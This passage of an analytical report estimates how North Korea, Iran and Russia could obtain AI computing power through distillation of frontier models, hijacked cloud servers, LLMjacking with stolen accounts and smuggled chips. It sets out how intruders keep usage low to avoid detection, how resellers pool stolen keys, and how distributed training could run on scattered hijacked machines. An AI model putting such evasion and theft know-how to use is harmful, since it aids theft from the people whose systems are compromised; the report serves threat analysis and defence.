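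Even the agencies describe only billions of tokens of distilled answers, while DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek implies 300 million, about a hundred-thousandth of that total, though it covers only the exchanges Anthropic detected with its own models. Distilled answers therefore can't have replaced the main training run. They could still have had a large effect on the final stages, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can teach a model to reason through problems or use tools.

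Some of the agencies' evidence is less precise than their conclusion. Their list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes Grok 4. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but xAI did not release Grok 4 until that July, so Grok 4's answers could have helped train only later versions. The list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which Moonshot could download freely.

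The evidence that the campaigns took place is stronger. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, but Google and OpenAI have reported similar activity. Fortune (2026) describes the boundary between theft and standard industry practice as contested, so the campaigns may not count as theft.

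Most likely, distillation has helped Chinese developers follow the American leaders more cheaply and closely, but they also needed their own large training runs and skilled engineers. Distillation can't easily put them ahead, because they can copy an ability only once they have access to a model that has it.

The distillation campaigns will also be hard to stop. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be easier to block than purchases of other people's conversations with the models. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to restrain Chinese developers.

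North Korea, Iran and Russia have little reason to run a large distillation campaign while Chinese companies publish the results. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, anyone who downloads the model already benefits from Claude's answers. A small campaign could still help with job B. Its 100 million tokens are about 50,000 exchanges, a third of what Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, and the training would take only about 29 GPU-hours. The teacher model's developer could notice the questions and close the accounts, but the state would keep the answers it had collected.

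## What does hijacking other people's computers yield?

One hijacked server could fine-tune a model overnight (job B) or run one for a few weeks, which would be a small part of job A. Even thousands of hijacked servers would be poorly suited to job C, because machines taken from many owners are hard to join into one training cluster.

Hijacking takes two forms. In the first, an intruder runs its own work on a victim's machines, either in the victim's building or in a cloud account the victim pays for. The intruder chooses the model, and no AI company sees its prompts. The second is the use of stolen AI accounts, called LLMjacking, which the security company Sysdig dates to May 2024. In both, intruders mostly get in with stolen passwords and keys or through servers their owners left open to the internet.

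### A spy group that used its victims' clouds

The clearest state-linked case involves UNC6508, the suspected Chinese espionage group that has also pursued AI research. On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that open-weight models had been found in breached cloud environments. Google suspects that UNC6508 installed them (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*), but it is not certain of this or that the group works for China.

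Google had already traced UNC6508's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023. The group broke into systems holding medical and scientific research data and stayed in some networks for more than a year. It wanted material on defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). Google later disrupted the campaign's infrastructure and warned the affected organisations.

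Running a model inside the victim's cloud lets the intruders avoid commercial providers, which can read their customers' prompts, as SiliconANGLE notes. The model could also sort stolen documents on the spot, so the intruders would need to send out only the useful ones. Saving money was probably not the main reason for using the victims' computers, since a Chinese group can rent servers at home or pay DeepSeek for answers.

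North Korea and Iran have at least as much reason to do this, because they have fewer safe places to host a model. North Korean hackers also have the skills. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says they used access to a company's cloud to steal millions in cryptocurrency. The UNC6508 case is weak evidence of how much computing power hijacking yields, because neither Ticong nor SiliconANGLE gives the number of chips or how long the models ran. Better figures exist for criminals, who have hijacked computers for years to mine cryptocurrency.

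### What criminals have hijacked

The largest recent campaign against AI computers targets Ray, a free program that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray's developers designed it for closed networks, but many users leave it reachable from the internet. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who took over such systems, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers may have been active since September 2024.

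Lumelsky and Elbaz, of the security company Oligo, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in their first study. They had confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys that other researchers had set up to attract attackers, according to CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation*. A June 2026 conference listing from OWASP (2026), a software security nonprofit, described the campaign as still active and gave the same figure for exposed systems.

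One hijacked cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent, or roughly 34 cents an hour per machine. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rent of an A100, the generation before the H100, at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of the machines can't have had one. The same $3 million would have rented about 100 A100s for a year. Such a cluster is worth much more to a cryptocurrency miner than to someone who wants to run a large model, because some cryptocurrencies can be mined on ordinary processors.

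A smaller campaign targeted machines more likely to have GPUs. It attacked servers running ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images that people often run on rented computers with powerful graphics cards. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) counted just over 1,000 exposed installations after filtering out decoys. According to the attackers' own records, which Censys recovered, one scan of about 6,400 addresses found 624 live installations. Of these, 214 were vulnerable, and the attackers took over 97.

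Some of the 97 may also have been decoys, since the attackers' logs show that they encountered many. The scripts contain comments in Russian, which is weak evidence about who wrote them and no evidence of a link to the Russian state.

A state looking for exposed machines would have to compete with these criminals. In both campaigns, the attackers' software shut down rival miners and blocked their connections. The ComfyUI attackers also configured some GPUs so that no other program could use them. Attackers would probably treat an AI model that filled a GPU as another rival and remove it.

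Botnets of home routers are no substitute for machines with GPUs, because routers have none. A June 2026 story about a Chinese "7777 botnet" training AI may be a garbled version of a report in The Register on router botnets.

### From hijacked machines to GPU-hours

The amount of computing that an intruder gets depends on four things:

GPU-hours = hosts × GPUs per host × dwell time in hours × share of capacity usable unnoticed

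If an intruder controls one server with eight H100s for 30 days and can use half its capacity without attracting attention, the yield is 8 GPUs × 720 hours × 0.5 = 2,880 GPU-hours. Renting that much would cost about $7,900 at October 2026 prices. Half is a reasonable guess, since the ShadowRay attackers limited themselves to about 60% of a machine's capacity to avoid detection.

The table varies the assumptions. The last row uses the 97 ComfyUI machines and assumes that each had one GPU.

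| Hijacked machines | Access lasts | Share used | GPU-hours | Compared with the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-GPU server | 8 hours | 50% | 32 | Just enough for job B |
| One 8-GPU server | 30 days | 50% | 2,880 | 4% of job A |
| One 8-GPU server | 1 year | 10% | 7,008 | 10% of job A |
| One 8-GPU server | 1 year | 50% | 35,040 | Half of job A |
| 97 single-GPU machines | 30 days | 50% | 34,920 | Half of job A, but only with small models |

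Job B needs only 29 GPU-hours, so one night on someone else's server would be enough. The state would keep the fine-tuned model even if the owner discovered the intrusion the next morning.

Job A is much more demanding. At 2,880 GPU-hours per server, it would take about 24 successful intrusions, with two servers running at any time and both replaced every month. A team that used its model only half the time could manage with 12. Access lasting more than a year, as UNC6508 had in some networks, would reduce the number further, but an intruder running a large model is much harder to hide.

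Job C would take about 120,000 such servers for a month, or 970,000 H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even the main training run of Kimi K2 would take about 700 servers.

The formula's estimate is also too high, because an intruder can share a server's computing time with its owner more easily than its memory. Amazon Ergo, for example, takes up at least 550 of the 640 gigabytes on an eight-H100 server even when idle. The owner's next large job would fail for lack of memory, and someone would investigate. An intruder who wants to run a strong model therefore needs to find idle machines or start new ones on the victim's cloud account.

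Google described an intruder who got into a company's cloud account with an exposed access token in April 2026, started GPU servers at the company's expense and asked for a higher GPU quota (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Cloud providers normally limit how many GPUs a customer can start, so controlling an account doesn't give an intruder unlimited chips. Asking for a higher quota also gives the provider a reason to look at the account.

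### Why scattered machines don't make a training cluster

In training, the machines repeatedly have to combine what they have learned, which is slow over ordinary internet connections.

If 100 hijacked eight-H100 servers each trained a copy of a 30-billion-parameter model, they would have to combine their corrections to the model regularly. At the chip speed assumed for the three jobs, and with the whole server available, processing 100,000 tokens between corrections would take each server about six seconds. Each correction is 60 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending it takes a fraction of a second in a modern data centre, where such a server may have 3,200 gigabits per second of network capacity. Over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, sending it and receiving the combined version takes about 16 minutes, so the GPUs would be idle more than 99% of the time.

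The hijackers would also keep losing servers. If access lasts 30 days on average, a group of 100 servers loses one about every seven hours. Job C's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers, which would lose one about every three and a half minutes. In an ordinary training run, the loss of one machine can stop all the others until the team restarts from a saved copy.

Mixed hardware makes this worse. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If every server gets the same amount of work, one A100 server makes all the H100 servers wait for it. The team could give slower servers less work, but it would have to rebalance the work each time it lost or gained a server.

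Newer training methods largely solve the problem of slow links. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. Streaming DiLoCo, a version from January 2025, also compresses the data they send and lets training continue during the exchange. In the example, servers that exchanged results every 500 steps, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, would communicate for about four minutes after every 47 minutes of work. If a host disappeared, the run could continue, losing only that host's latest contribution.

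Trial-and-error training suits scattered machines even better, because most of the work is a model attempting tasks, which each machine can do alone. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on computers contributed from around the world. But its contributors were willing and could leave their machines running openly.

Memory is still a serious limit on model size. Training all of a model's parameters usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the server must hold the corrections and running averages as well as the weights. If each host keeps a full copy of the model, a host with eight H100s can therefore train at most 40 billion parameters. Job B can use a larger model because fine-tuning can leave most of the weights unchanged. Splitting one model across several hosts avoids the limit, but the hosts must then exchange data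 much more often.

The traffic would be conspicuous too. At full speed, each server in the example would send and receive about 850 gigabytes a day, and each would hold a copy of the model that investigators could find. If used half the time, the 100 servers would supply 288,000 GPU-hours in a month, perhaps enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch. The newer methods therefore make such a training run conceivable, but a state could download a better model for free.

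### Stolen accounts

LLMjacking avoids these difficulties because the victim's provider supplies both the model and the chips. It can also yield far more in a short time. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated. In one case, an intruder called a model more than 500,000 times in under eight hours, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). Google linked the intruder to a resale service that left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

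It is unclear whether all of those charges came from the same eight hours. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a summary from Google that gives charges of more than $100,000 a day in some cases and totals of up to $1 million before anyone cut off access. Either figure is far above $7,900, the value of a month's use of half a hijacked server. The comparison makes LLMjacking look somewhat better than it is, since the provider's prices include its profit and the thief gets no control of the chips.

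Other cases were as fast. In May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to Business Standard (2026), in a case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. Some victims in Google's cases had never switched on AI services, so the intruders switched them on.

Buyers can get access without hacking anything themselves, because resellers pool stolen keys behind a single connection, which Google calls an "LLM Mixer", and sell access to it. The service in the $1 million case charged about $60 a month for unlimited use. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250, which makes the discount 40% to 76%. Techzine reports discounts of 40% to 60% for an earlier campaign. *黑客盯上AI“金矿* (龙) reports discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

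Average prices for stolen accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026 because of rising demand, according to Mitchell. The cost is still trivial for a government.

There appears to be plenty of AI access to steal. In a separate campaign in spring 2026, attackers took less than six hours to collect more than 23,800 passwords, keys and other secrets, including keys for AI services, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes about 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, though a session is not necessarily a successful theft. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some attackers have automated the work with an AI agent that takes over exposed models and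 uses them to steal more credentials.

This abundance makes LLMjacking more reliable than any single key. A mixer can switch to another key when one stops working, and 龙 reports that some sellers promise to replace blocked accounts for free. A team could use such a service for months without knowing how many victims had paid for it.

Google attributes the intrusions in its November report to financially motivated criminals, so they are evidence of what a state could buy or copy. A buyer would face the same risk of exposure as with any resold account. A team that wanted secrecy would be safer running an open model on a victim's machine, as UNC6508 apparently concluded.

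### How owners notice

The first sign of LLMjacking is often the victim's cloud bill. Spending jumps suddenly, whereas cryptocurrency miners tend to run up charges gradually. A provider's alerts can reveal the jump within hours, but only if the customer has set them up and someone reads them. Johan Steyn, an AI consultant whom Tredger interviewed, thinks most organisations have no real-time alerts on AI spending. An intruder who starts on a Friday night might therefore go unnoticed until Monday morning.

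Spending caps would limit the loss even if nobody checked the bills. Allan Juma of the security company ESET told Tredger that large organisations struggle to review their bills consistently, and recommends that both security staff and accountants see them. In one of Google's cases, the intruder repeatedly checked the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

Hijacked servers in the victim's own building produce no cloud bill. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running eight H100s day and night adds at most about $800 a month to the electricity bill, which a large university would hardly notice. Its researchers are more likely to complain that jobs are running slowly or failing. Administrators may also see GPUs working when no one has booked them, or a login from a country where the organisation has no staff. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* recommends usage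 quotas, alerts for unusual activity and detailed records of requests to private models.

Discovering the theft doesn't always end it. Ticong warns that resetting a stolen password doesn't remove servers or scheduled jobs the intruder has set up. An owner who only resets the password could keep paying for computing used for someone else's model.

An intruder may get more computing from a hacked server by using it lightly for a long time than heavily for a short time. One server used at 10% of capacity for a year yields 7,008 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the same server used at 50% for a month. Light use suits someone who needs a small model occasionally, but a large model would still fill the server's memory, however rarely the intruder used it.

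Attackers can best hide an AI workload in organisations whose computing use is already high or hard to predict. Ticong notes that research institutes, the kind of victim UNC6508 chose, use so much computing power that their staff may overlook the extra load. According to 龙, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that a company that has just installed AI systems may consider a sharp rise in computing use perfectly normal. Hijacking should become easier to spot once the company has a few months of records to compare against, unless it keeps adding new systems.

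## What have North Korea, Iran and Russia been found to do?

Of the three states, Russia has the most AI hardware that outsiders can document, and North Korea's hackers are the best-documented users of AI. Evidence about Iran's hardware and its hackers' use of AI is thin. Hackers from all three states have used commercial AI services, but none is publicly known to have run AI work on hijacked computers. All three states can afford a server for job A, so a shortage of chips and skilled people probably limits them more than price does.

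### North Korea's money and suppliers

On about 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. By 23 November the US government had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the theft at $6.3 billion, which would leave about $3.4 billion missing. North Korea's government will receive less than that. A researcher told Greig's publication that the group responsible usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage.

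The Binance theft was about three times as large as all the cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2025. In *The Offline Turn*, the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 puts the 2025 total at $2.02 billion. ISW, an American think tank that studies wars and militaries, reports a similar figure from an international sanctions-monitoring team and says it was nearly double the 2024 amount.

At twice the Chinese black-market price, the eight H100s for job A would cost $800,000, or about 0.025% of the money still missing from Binance. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at the ordinary Chinese price would cost 1.5% of it. North Korea can also avoid some of the banking problems that other sanctioned buyers face by paying in cryptocurrency. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that North Korea buys fuel and military equipment this way, and a chip dealer might also accept cryptocurrency.

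North Korea's links with China make delivery easier. ISW notes that in April 2026, a month after passenger trains and flights resumed, trade between the two countries reached its highest monthly level since November 2017. Russia helped in 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that investigated North Korean sanctions evasion, so outsiders now know less about what crosses the border. Russia and North Korea also signed an agreement in June 2024 that includes cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. It is hard to find evidence that the agreement has brought North Korea any chips.

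The Straits Times' *Guns from US smuggled into North Korea by Hong Kong network* (2026) describes a network that smuggled American firearms to North Korea through Hong Kong, hidden among North Korean diplomats' household belongings on a cargo ship. An eight-GPU server is about the size of a small refrigerator, so a similar shipment could hold several. The case is evidence that smugglers can move small, valuable cargoes by this route, although it did not involve chips.

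### Which chips North Korea has

The only chips researchers have named in North Korea's case are old. INSS, a South Korean state think tank, reported in June 2026 that North Korea uses three products for AI development and military applications: Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016; Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018; and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a smartphone processor. According to ISW's summary, INSS also found that North Korea gets export-controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere.

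An earlier INSS report, from November 2025, named a "GeForce RTX 2700", according to Particle.news' *South Korean Report*. Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, so this is probably a misprint for the RTX 2070. North Korean researchers used the card in studies of facial recognition, tracking several moving objects at once, voice synthesis and accent identification. They tried to make these programs faster and more accurate with little computing power, as one would expect of a laboratory with only gaming cards.

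The table shows how far such cards fall short of what the largest open models need. It includes the RTX 4060, the most popular card on Russia's AI market, and the H100 for comparison.

| Chip | Launched | Memory | Chips needed to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla P100 | 2016 | 16 GB | 88 |
| GeForce RTX 2070 | 2018 | 8 GB | 175 |
| GeForce RTX 4060 | 2023 | 8 GB | 175 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 18 |

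The first three set-ups would be impractical because the cards would spend nearly all their time passing data to one another. A single P100 could just about hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Job B is more realistic. A P100 has about a fiftieth of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so eight P100s would need roughly eight days for a job that takes eight H100s under four hours. North Korea could therefore adapt a medium-sized open model to its own needs even with the hardware INSS lists.

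North Korea may have high-end chips. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) quotes a source in China who says state agencies have been ordering top-of-the-line GPUs, some costing tens of thousands of dollars each. The buyers are mostly powerful agencies that oversee hacking teams or military research. North Korean trading companies smuggle the goods across the border from the Chinese provinces of Liaoning and Jilin because Chinese customs would not clear them.

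The price fits an H100 or a similar chip, since an RTX 2070 sold for about $500 new. But the report relies on one anonymous person and gives neither models nor quantities. It is compatible with the INSS findings if different institutions have different equipment. INSS drew at least partly on published research, and a hacking unit has no reason to publish papers about its new servers. The INSS list is therefore best read as the minimum that North Korea has. How much more it might have is unknown, but a few dozen modern GPUs would not be surprising, given the country's money and its border with China.

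### How North Korean hackers use AI

The strongest evidence of a sanctioned state running its own models comes from Genians, a South Korean security company. In August 2026 it published an analysis of servers used by Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's military intelligence agency. The group had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three free programs for running open-weight models locally. Ollama had created the key files it generates on first launch, so someone had at least started it.

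Kimsuky had also set up a GPT4All feature that finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model to answer questions. A group that steals thousands of files could use this to find the few worth reading. Other files included the speech-recognition model Whisper, which can turn recorded calls into searchable text, and software for running models on Nvidia GPUs. The GPU software suggests that the group had Nvidia GPUs or hoped to use some, but it doesn't show which ones.

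Genians found no training data and no fine-tuned models, and judged that the group was still learning to build existing models into its tools. Many of the saved web pages were introductory guides in Korean, including one on extracting text from audio files. This is a modest version of job A. All three programs can run small models on an ordinary PC, so the finding is weak evidence about North Korea's chip supply. It is better evidence that the group, or at least this team, lacked experience.

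The finding comes from a single company, Genians, which sells security products. Cyberwarrior76 reports that news agencies said they could not verify it independently, but still considers it credible because the details are specific and fit the group's earlier behaviour. Genians also found North Korean spellings in the operators' typing. The attribution seems fairly strong, although a second investigation would help.

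The group used commercial models as well as local ones. One operator wrote a question in Korean about switching off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it with Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, an AI programming tool. In a follow-up, Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* analysed 29 decoy documents and found that only 11 were distinct. Some carried the name of opencode, an AI coding agent, in their file data and still contained placeholders such as "(temporary value)" because nobody had checked them carefully. Opencode works with many models, open and closed, so its name doesn't show which model wrote the text.

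Microsoft and OpenAI first publicly described North Korean use of commercial chatbots in February 2024, when the hacking group Kimsuky was using OpenAI's models to research software flaws and draft deceptive emails. In 2025 the group used ChatGPT to forge a South Korean military identity card. That August, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its models to get jobs at large American companies and then to do the work. Anthropic said some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without the models.

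In a more recent case involving a larger sum, Greig reports that US authorities disrupted cloud infrastructure that North Korean hackers had used to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The hackers lured victims into fake video meetings, sometimes with AI-generated videos of well-known people in the industry. The case confirms that North Korean teams can get cloud services, but it isn't evidence that they have rented GPUs, because ordinary web servers would have been enough for most of the scheme. An earlier paper for 38 North, summarised by hi-tech.ua, described GPU rental only as a possibility.

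In November 2026, Google described a suspected North Korean group that exploited AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). Programmers often let coding assistants run commands and install software, which makes them attractive targets.

### North Korean workers at AI companies

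North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, and some of them look for jobs in AI. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (February 2026) describes one worker who got an interview with an AI organisation through a recruiter in Florida. The worker copied the interview's live subtitles into a language model and used its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in the worker that day, all for AI development roles.

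This example comes from a researcher's unpublished notes, so outsiders can't check it, but the wider scheme is much better documented. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of 187 computer devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). Two weeks later the Treasury imposed sanctions on eight North Koreans and two Russians over such schemes (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*).

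Most of these workers are there to earn a salary. 38 North reports that some have permission to steal intellectual property, and that a job at an AI company gives them training and access to private technology. A worker with access to model weights might copy them, and one with access to the company's GPUs could run private jobs on them without breaking in. There is no public case of a North Korean worker doing either at a frontier laboratory. The skills these workers learn may matter more in the long run, given how basic Kimsuky's reading material was.

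Returning workers could join Research Center 227, an AI unit set up by North Korea's military intelligence agency. It reportedly recruited about 90 specialists and began work in Pyongyang in March 2025. These details come mainly from the security company DTEX and Daily NK. No public evidence connects the centre to a particular hacking campaign, and the number of staff does not indicate how many chips they share.

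### Russia

Russia has a far larger economy than North Korea, and its companies could buy advanced GPUs legally until 2022. Yandex and Sber built supercomputers with Nvidia A100s before the invasion of Ukraine. Those machines are still part of the country's supply, though they are much slower than H100s.

The largest documented shipment since then came from India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences had exported 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight Nvidia or AMD GPUs, so the shipment would contain 8,888 GPUs if every server was full. That works out to about $33,800 per GPU, including its share of the server, compared with around $50,000 for a smuggled H100 in China.

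The price may have been lower because the trade needed less secrecy. The servers could enter India legally, and India does not enforce American sanctions on Russia. Customs declarations may also leave out some of what the final buyer paid.

The servers went to trading companies, and their final users are not publicly known. The servers may well be spread across many organisations. If one buyer connected all the GPUs, and they were all H100s or equally fast, they would need about 12 megawatts of power. They could complete Kimi K2's main training run (2 million GPU-hours) in nine or ten days and DeepSeek-V4's (7 million) in 33 days. Job C would take four and a half years.

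The shipment is good evidence of what Russia could obtain in 2024 but weaker evidence about 2026, because the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya shortly after Bloomberg's report and the route may have closed. Still, in only five months, one Indian company moved the equivalent of over 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China.

More recent figures show that many of the cards sold in Russia are small. Russian buyers spent 62.7 billion roubles (roughly $750 million at 2025 exchange rates) on GPU-based AI accelerators in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, according to the Russian analysts TAdviser. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* reports the figure. Nvidia cards made up about 84% of units sold. The best seller was the RTX 4060, a gaming card that costs around $300 in the West.

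The whole amount would have bought about 15,000 H100s at Chinese black-market prices. Russians clearly didn't spend it all on H100s, but the figures don't show how many large GPUs they did buy. The RTX 4060 is popular by number of units sold, which shows what most customers buy. But an H100 costs over a hundred times as much as a gaming card, so a few banks and state agencies could still account for much of the money.

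Nvidia products reach Russia through unofficial dealers in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India, who charge a premium. Allen Maggard of C4ADS told Tom's Hardware that the defence industry can still afford Western chips for individual weapons, but the civilian technology sector can't afford enough of them to expand. He expects Russia to depend increasingly on Chinese electronics.

In May 2026 German Gref, chief executive of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, said he hoped to run the bank's own AI model, GigaChat, on Chinese chips. *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (Bryanski, 2026) reports that Gref did not name a chip and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950. That chip is China's most advanced but still trails Nvidia's H200.

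The queue for Huawei's AI chips is long. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei aimed to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue. If all of that revenue came from the 950PR, the average price would be $16,000, and ByteDance's $5.6 billion order would cover 350,000 chips, nearly half the year's target. Sberbank could probably get a few thousand if Beijing wanted to help, but a Chinese company would then have to wait longer.

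Russian companies use Chinese open-weight models, as T-Bank does with Qwen, and Russian state hackers have used one too. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber-emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that sent requests to an Alibaba coding model hosted by Hugging Face and ran the commands it got back. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group in Russian military intelligence. Google later judged that the malware probably used stolen access tokens. The model had only 32 billion parameters, so APT28 could have run it on a single good GPU, but a well-known service may have been more convenient because traffic to Hugging Face looks ordinary.

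The 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosure that named Kimsuky also covered APT28, a Russian hacking group. The group had asked OpenAI's models about satellite communications and radar, and used them for help with scripts.

### Iran

Iran has money and experienced buyers, but hardly any public evidence connects them to AI chips. Oil is the country's main source of foreign currency, and China has long been its biggest customer. Even in a bad year, oil income would cover the $800,000 for job A many times over.

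US cases from 2026 describe front companies that bought American networking and test equipment, but not AI chips, for Iran. The purchases are not a sign that Iran was building AI clusters, because test equipment has many uses in weapons and telecommunications. But a front that can buy a restricted network switch could probably also order a server, and a training cluster needs fast switches as well as GPUs.

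Reliable counts of Iran's GPUs are hard to find, as are documented cases of Iranian agencies renting GPU servers abroad or Iranian hackers running open-weight models themselves. Iran legalised Bitcoin mining in 2019 and has large mining farms, but modern Bitcoin miners use chips that can perform only one kind of calculation, so they can't run an AI model.

Iranian use of commercial AI is well established. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that a group linked to the Revolutionary Guards had used OpenAI's models to write deceptive emails and work on code. OpenAI later closed ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian influence operation had used to write about the US presidential election. In January 2025 Google said that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed hackers it tracked. These reports cover only the companies' own services.

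The lack of hardware evidence partly reflects where people have looked. South Korea pays a state think tank to study North Korea, and Russian customs data allowed Bloomberg to trace the Dell servers. A purchase of eight GPUs for an office in Tehran could easily go unnoticed. Iran may therefore have some modern AI chips, but it would be wrong to assume that it has as many as Russia.

The UN restored its sanctions on Iran in September 2025, but China and Russia reject them. The sanctions also focus on nuclear, missile and arms-related trade and, unlike the North Korean sanctions, don't ban electronics in general. A Chinese dealer who sells GPUs to an Iranian company therefore mainly risks US penalties.

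### AI work on hijacked machines

The Kimsuky servers come closest to a possible case of a state running an AI model on hijacked computers. Genians calls them the group's own infrastructure but doesn't say whether Kimsuky owned them, rented them or took them from someone else. Hacking groups often control their malware from computers they have broken into. If Kimsuky hijacked these servers, North Korea would be the first of the three states known to have run a model this way. The case belongs with those involving front companies and false accounts if the group rented them.

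APT28's malware ran on victims' computers, but the AI model it used ran on servers behind Hugging Face's service. If Google is right that the malware used stolen tokens, this was a small case of LLMjacking. It is the clearest such case for any of the three states, and the group needed only enough computing power to generate short lists of commands.

Google suspects the hacking group UNC6508 of running models in victims' clouds, but has tied the group to China. The North Korean hackers who broke into a company's cloud stole cryptocurrency, not computing time.

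North Korea and Iran have mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines. In 2017 a North Korean group called Andariel took over a South Korean company's server and mined about 70 coins of Monero, then worth roughly $25,000. In November 2022 the US agencies CISA and the FBI reported that hackers backed by the Iranian government had installed mining software on a federal agency's network. These cases show that state hackers are willing to use stolen computing power, but the machines may not have been able to run a large model, since ordinary processors can mine Monero. A state that mines on hijacked office computers would need to hack a different kind of victim to start job A.

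Investigators might have missed some cases, because an owner who finds an unknown program using a GPU may assume it is a cryptocurrency miner and delete it. But the three states' hackers have had easier options, including free models on their own computers and commercial accounts, and public reports suggest they have mostly used those.

### What all three get from China

North Korea has relied on open models, commercial accounts and small purchases of hardware smuggled from China. Its IT workers could also steal model weights, though they are not known to have done so. Russia has bought hardware through intermediaries on a much larger scale and is turning to Chinese chips and models. For Iran, only the use of commercial AI accounts is well documented. Its procurement fronts could also be used to smuggle chips or rent servers, but this is inferred from how they have obtained other goods.

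China matters to North Korea, Iran and Russia in different ways. North Korea depends most on Chinese territory, because its smugglers bring GPUs across the land border and Chinese launderers turn the cryptocurrency its hackers steal into usable money. Beijing could make smuggling and laundering harder by enforcing its own laws and the UN ban. A crackdown looks unlikely, because trade between China and North Korea is growing and Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026.

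Russia can trade with China openly but needs chips in larger quantities. Its main problem is that Chinese companies want the same chips. If Huawei makes enough to satisfy them, Sberbank could become an ordinary Huawei customer, and smuggled Nvidia chips would matter less. Until then, Russia has to compete for both Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips on the Chinese black market.

Iran could use the same dealers as Russia, and it earns money in China from oil sales. As Chinese companies replace their older GPUs, the used ones might become available to all three states. Used A100s are of little interest to a developer trying to match the leading American developers, but sixteen of them, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 4 bits with memory left over.

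## How do the routes compare on the same job?

For a year's work on one server (job A), renting through an intermediary is probably the cheapest dependable source of computing power. A smuggled server costs more upfront but less per hour if the state keeps it busy for over two years. Public figures for what an intrusion costs a state are hard to find, so hijacking could be far cheaper or far more expensive than either. Any of the three could supply enough computing power for a short fine-tuning run (job B), but none is likely to give North Korea, Iran or Russia enough for near-frontier training (job C).

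### The cost of a useful hour

One formula covers all three sources of computing power:

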